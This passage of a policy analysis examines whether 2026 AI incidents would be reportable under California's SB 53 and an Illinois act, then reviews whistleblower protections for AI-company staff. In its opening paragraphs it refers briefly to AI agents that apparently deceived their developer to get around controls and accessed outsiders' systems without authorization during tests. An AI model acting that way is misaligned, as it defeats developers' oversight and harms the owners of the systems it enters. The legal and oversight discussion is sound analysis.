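It is far from clear that the law would have required companies to report these cases. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois act define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same way. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which has been reported in the 2026 cases. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might meet that description,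 but Anthropic's cases probably wouldn't if the main cause was a badly configured test.

Even a reportable incident may not become public. California gives companies 15 days to tell the state, and Illinois will give them 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from public records laws. The public gets yearly summaries without names. Lawmakers could partly fix this by adding a simpler category of reportable incident, such as any unauthorized access to an outsider's systems during a test, and by requiring the company to publish a short account once the victim is safe.

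According to Reuters, the Accord's signatories have since agreed to announce by 31 December how they will make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

### Whistleblowing

Some faults are visible only to people inside the company. An auditor who asks for every run of a test has to trust that the company has handed them all over. The engineer who ran the test would know if one was missing, or if a manager had rewritten the conclusion.

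The Future of Life Institute lists whistleblower protections among the industry's transparency gaps. If a company publishes its policy, outsiders can see whom employees can contact and what protection they have. An unpublished policy might be just as good, but former staff and job applicants can't check it.

The institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticizing a company. It advised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to each establish a whistleblowing policy and publish it.

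SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers or breaches of the law, whatever their company's policy is. A developer can't punish them for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or use a contract to stop them. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

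The protection for reporting a breach matters most for test results. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports that a system card hides a dangerous result should be protected. An employee who thinks the company chose a poor test but described it honestly has a weaker claim to protection, because choosing a poor test isn't in itself a breach.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This helps the employee, since the company usually holds most of the evidence about its reasons.

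The main weakness of these protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist on the testing team probably qualifies, but a software engineer who notices that someone deleted a test run might not. Contractors and outside testers aren't employees of the developer, so they may have to rely on other laws. The protections also don't cover going to a journalist, which might be the quickest way to warn the public about a misleading report.

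Illinois copied most of these rules, including the narrow definition of who is covered. But it lets employees report to its emergency management agency as well as the Attorney General, and use an existing workplace rights hotline.
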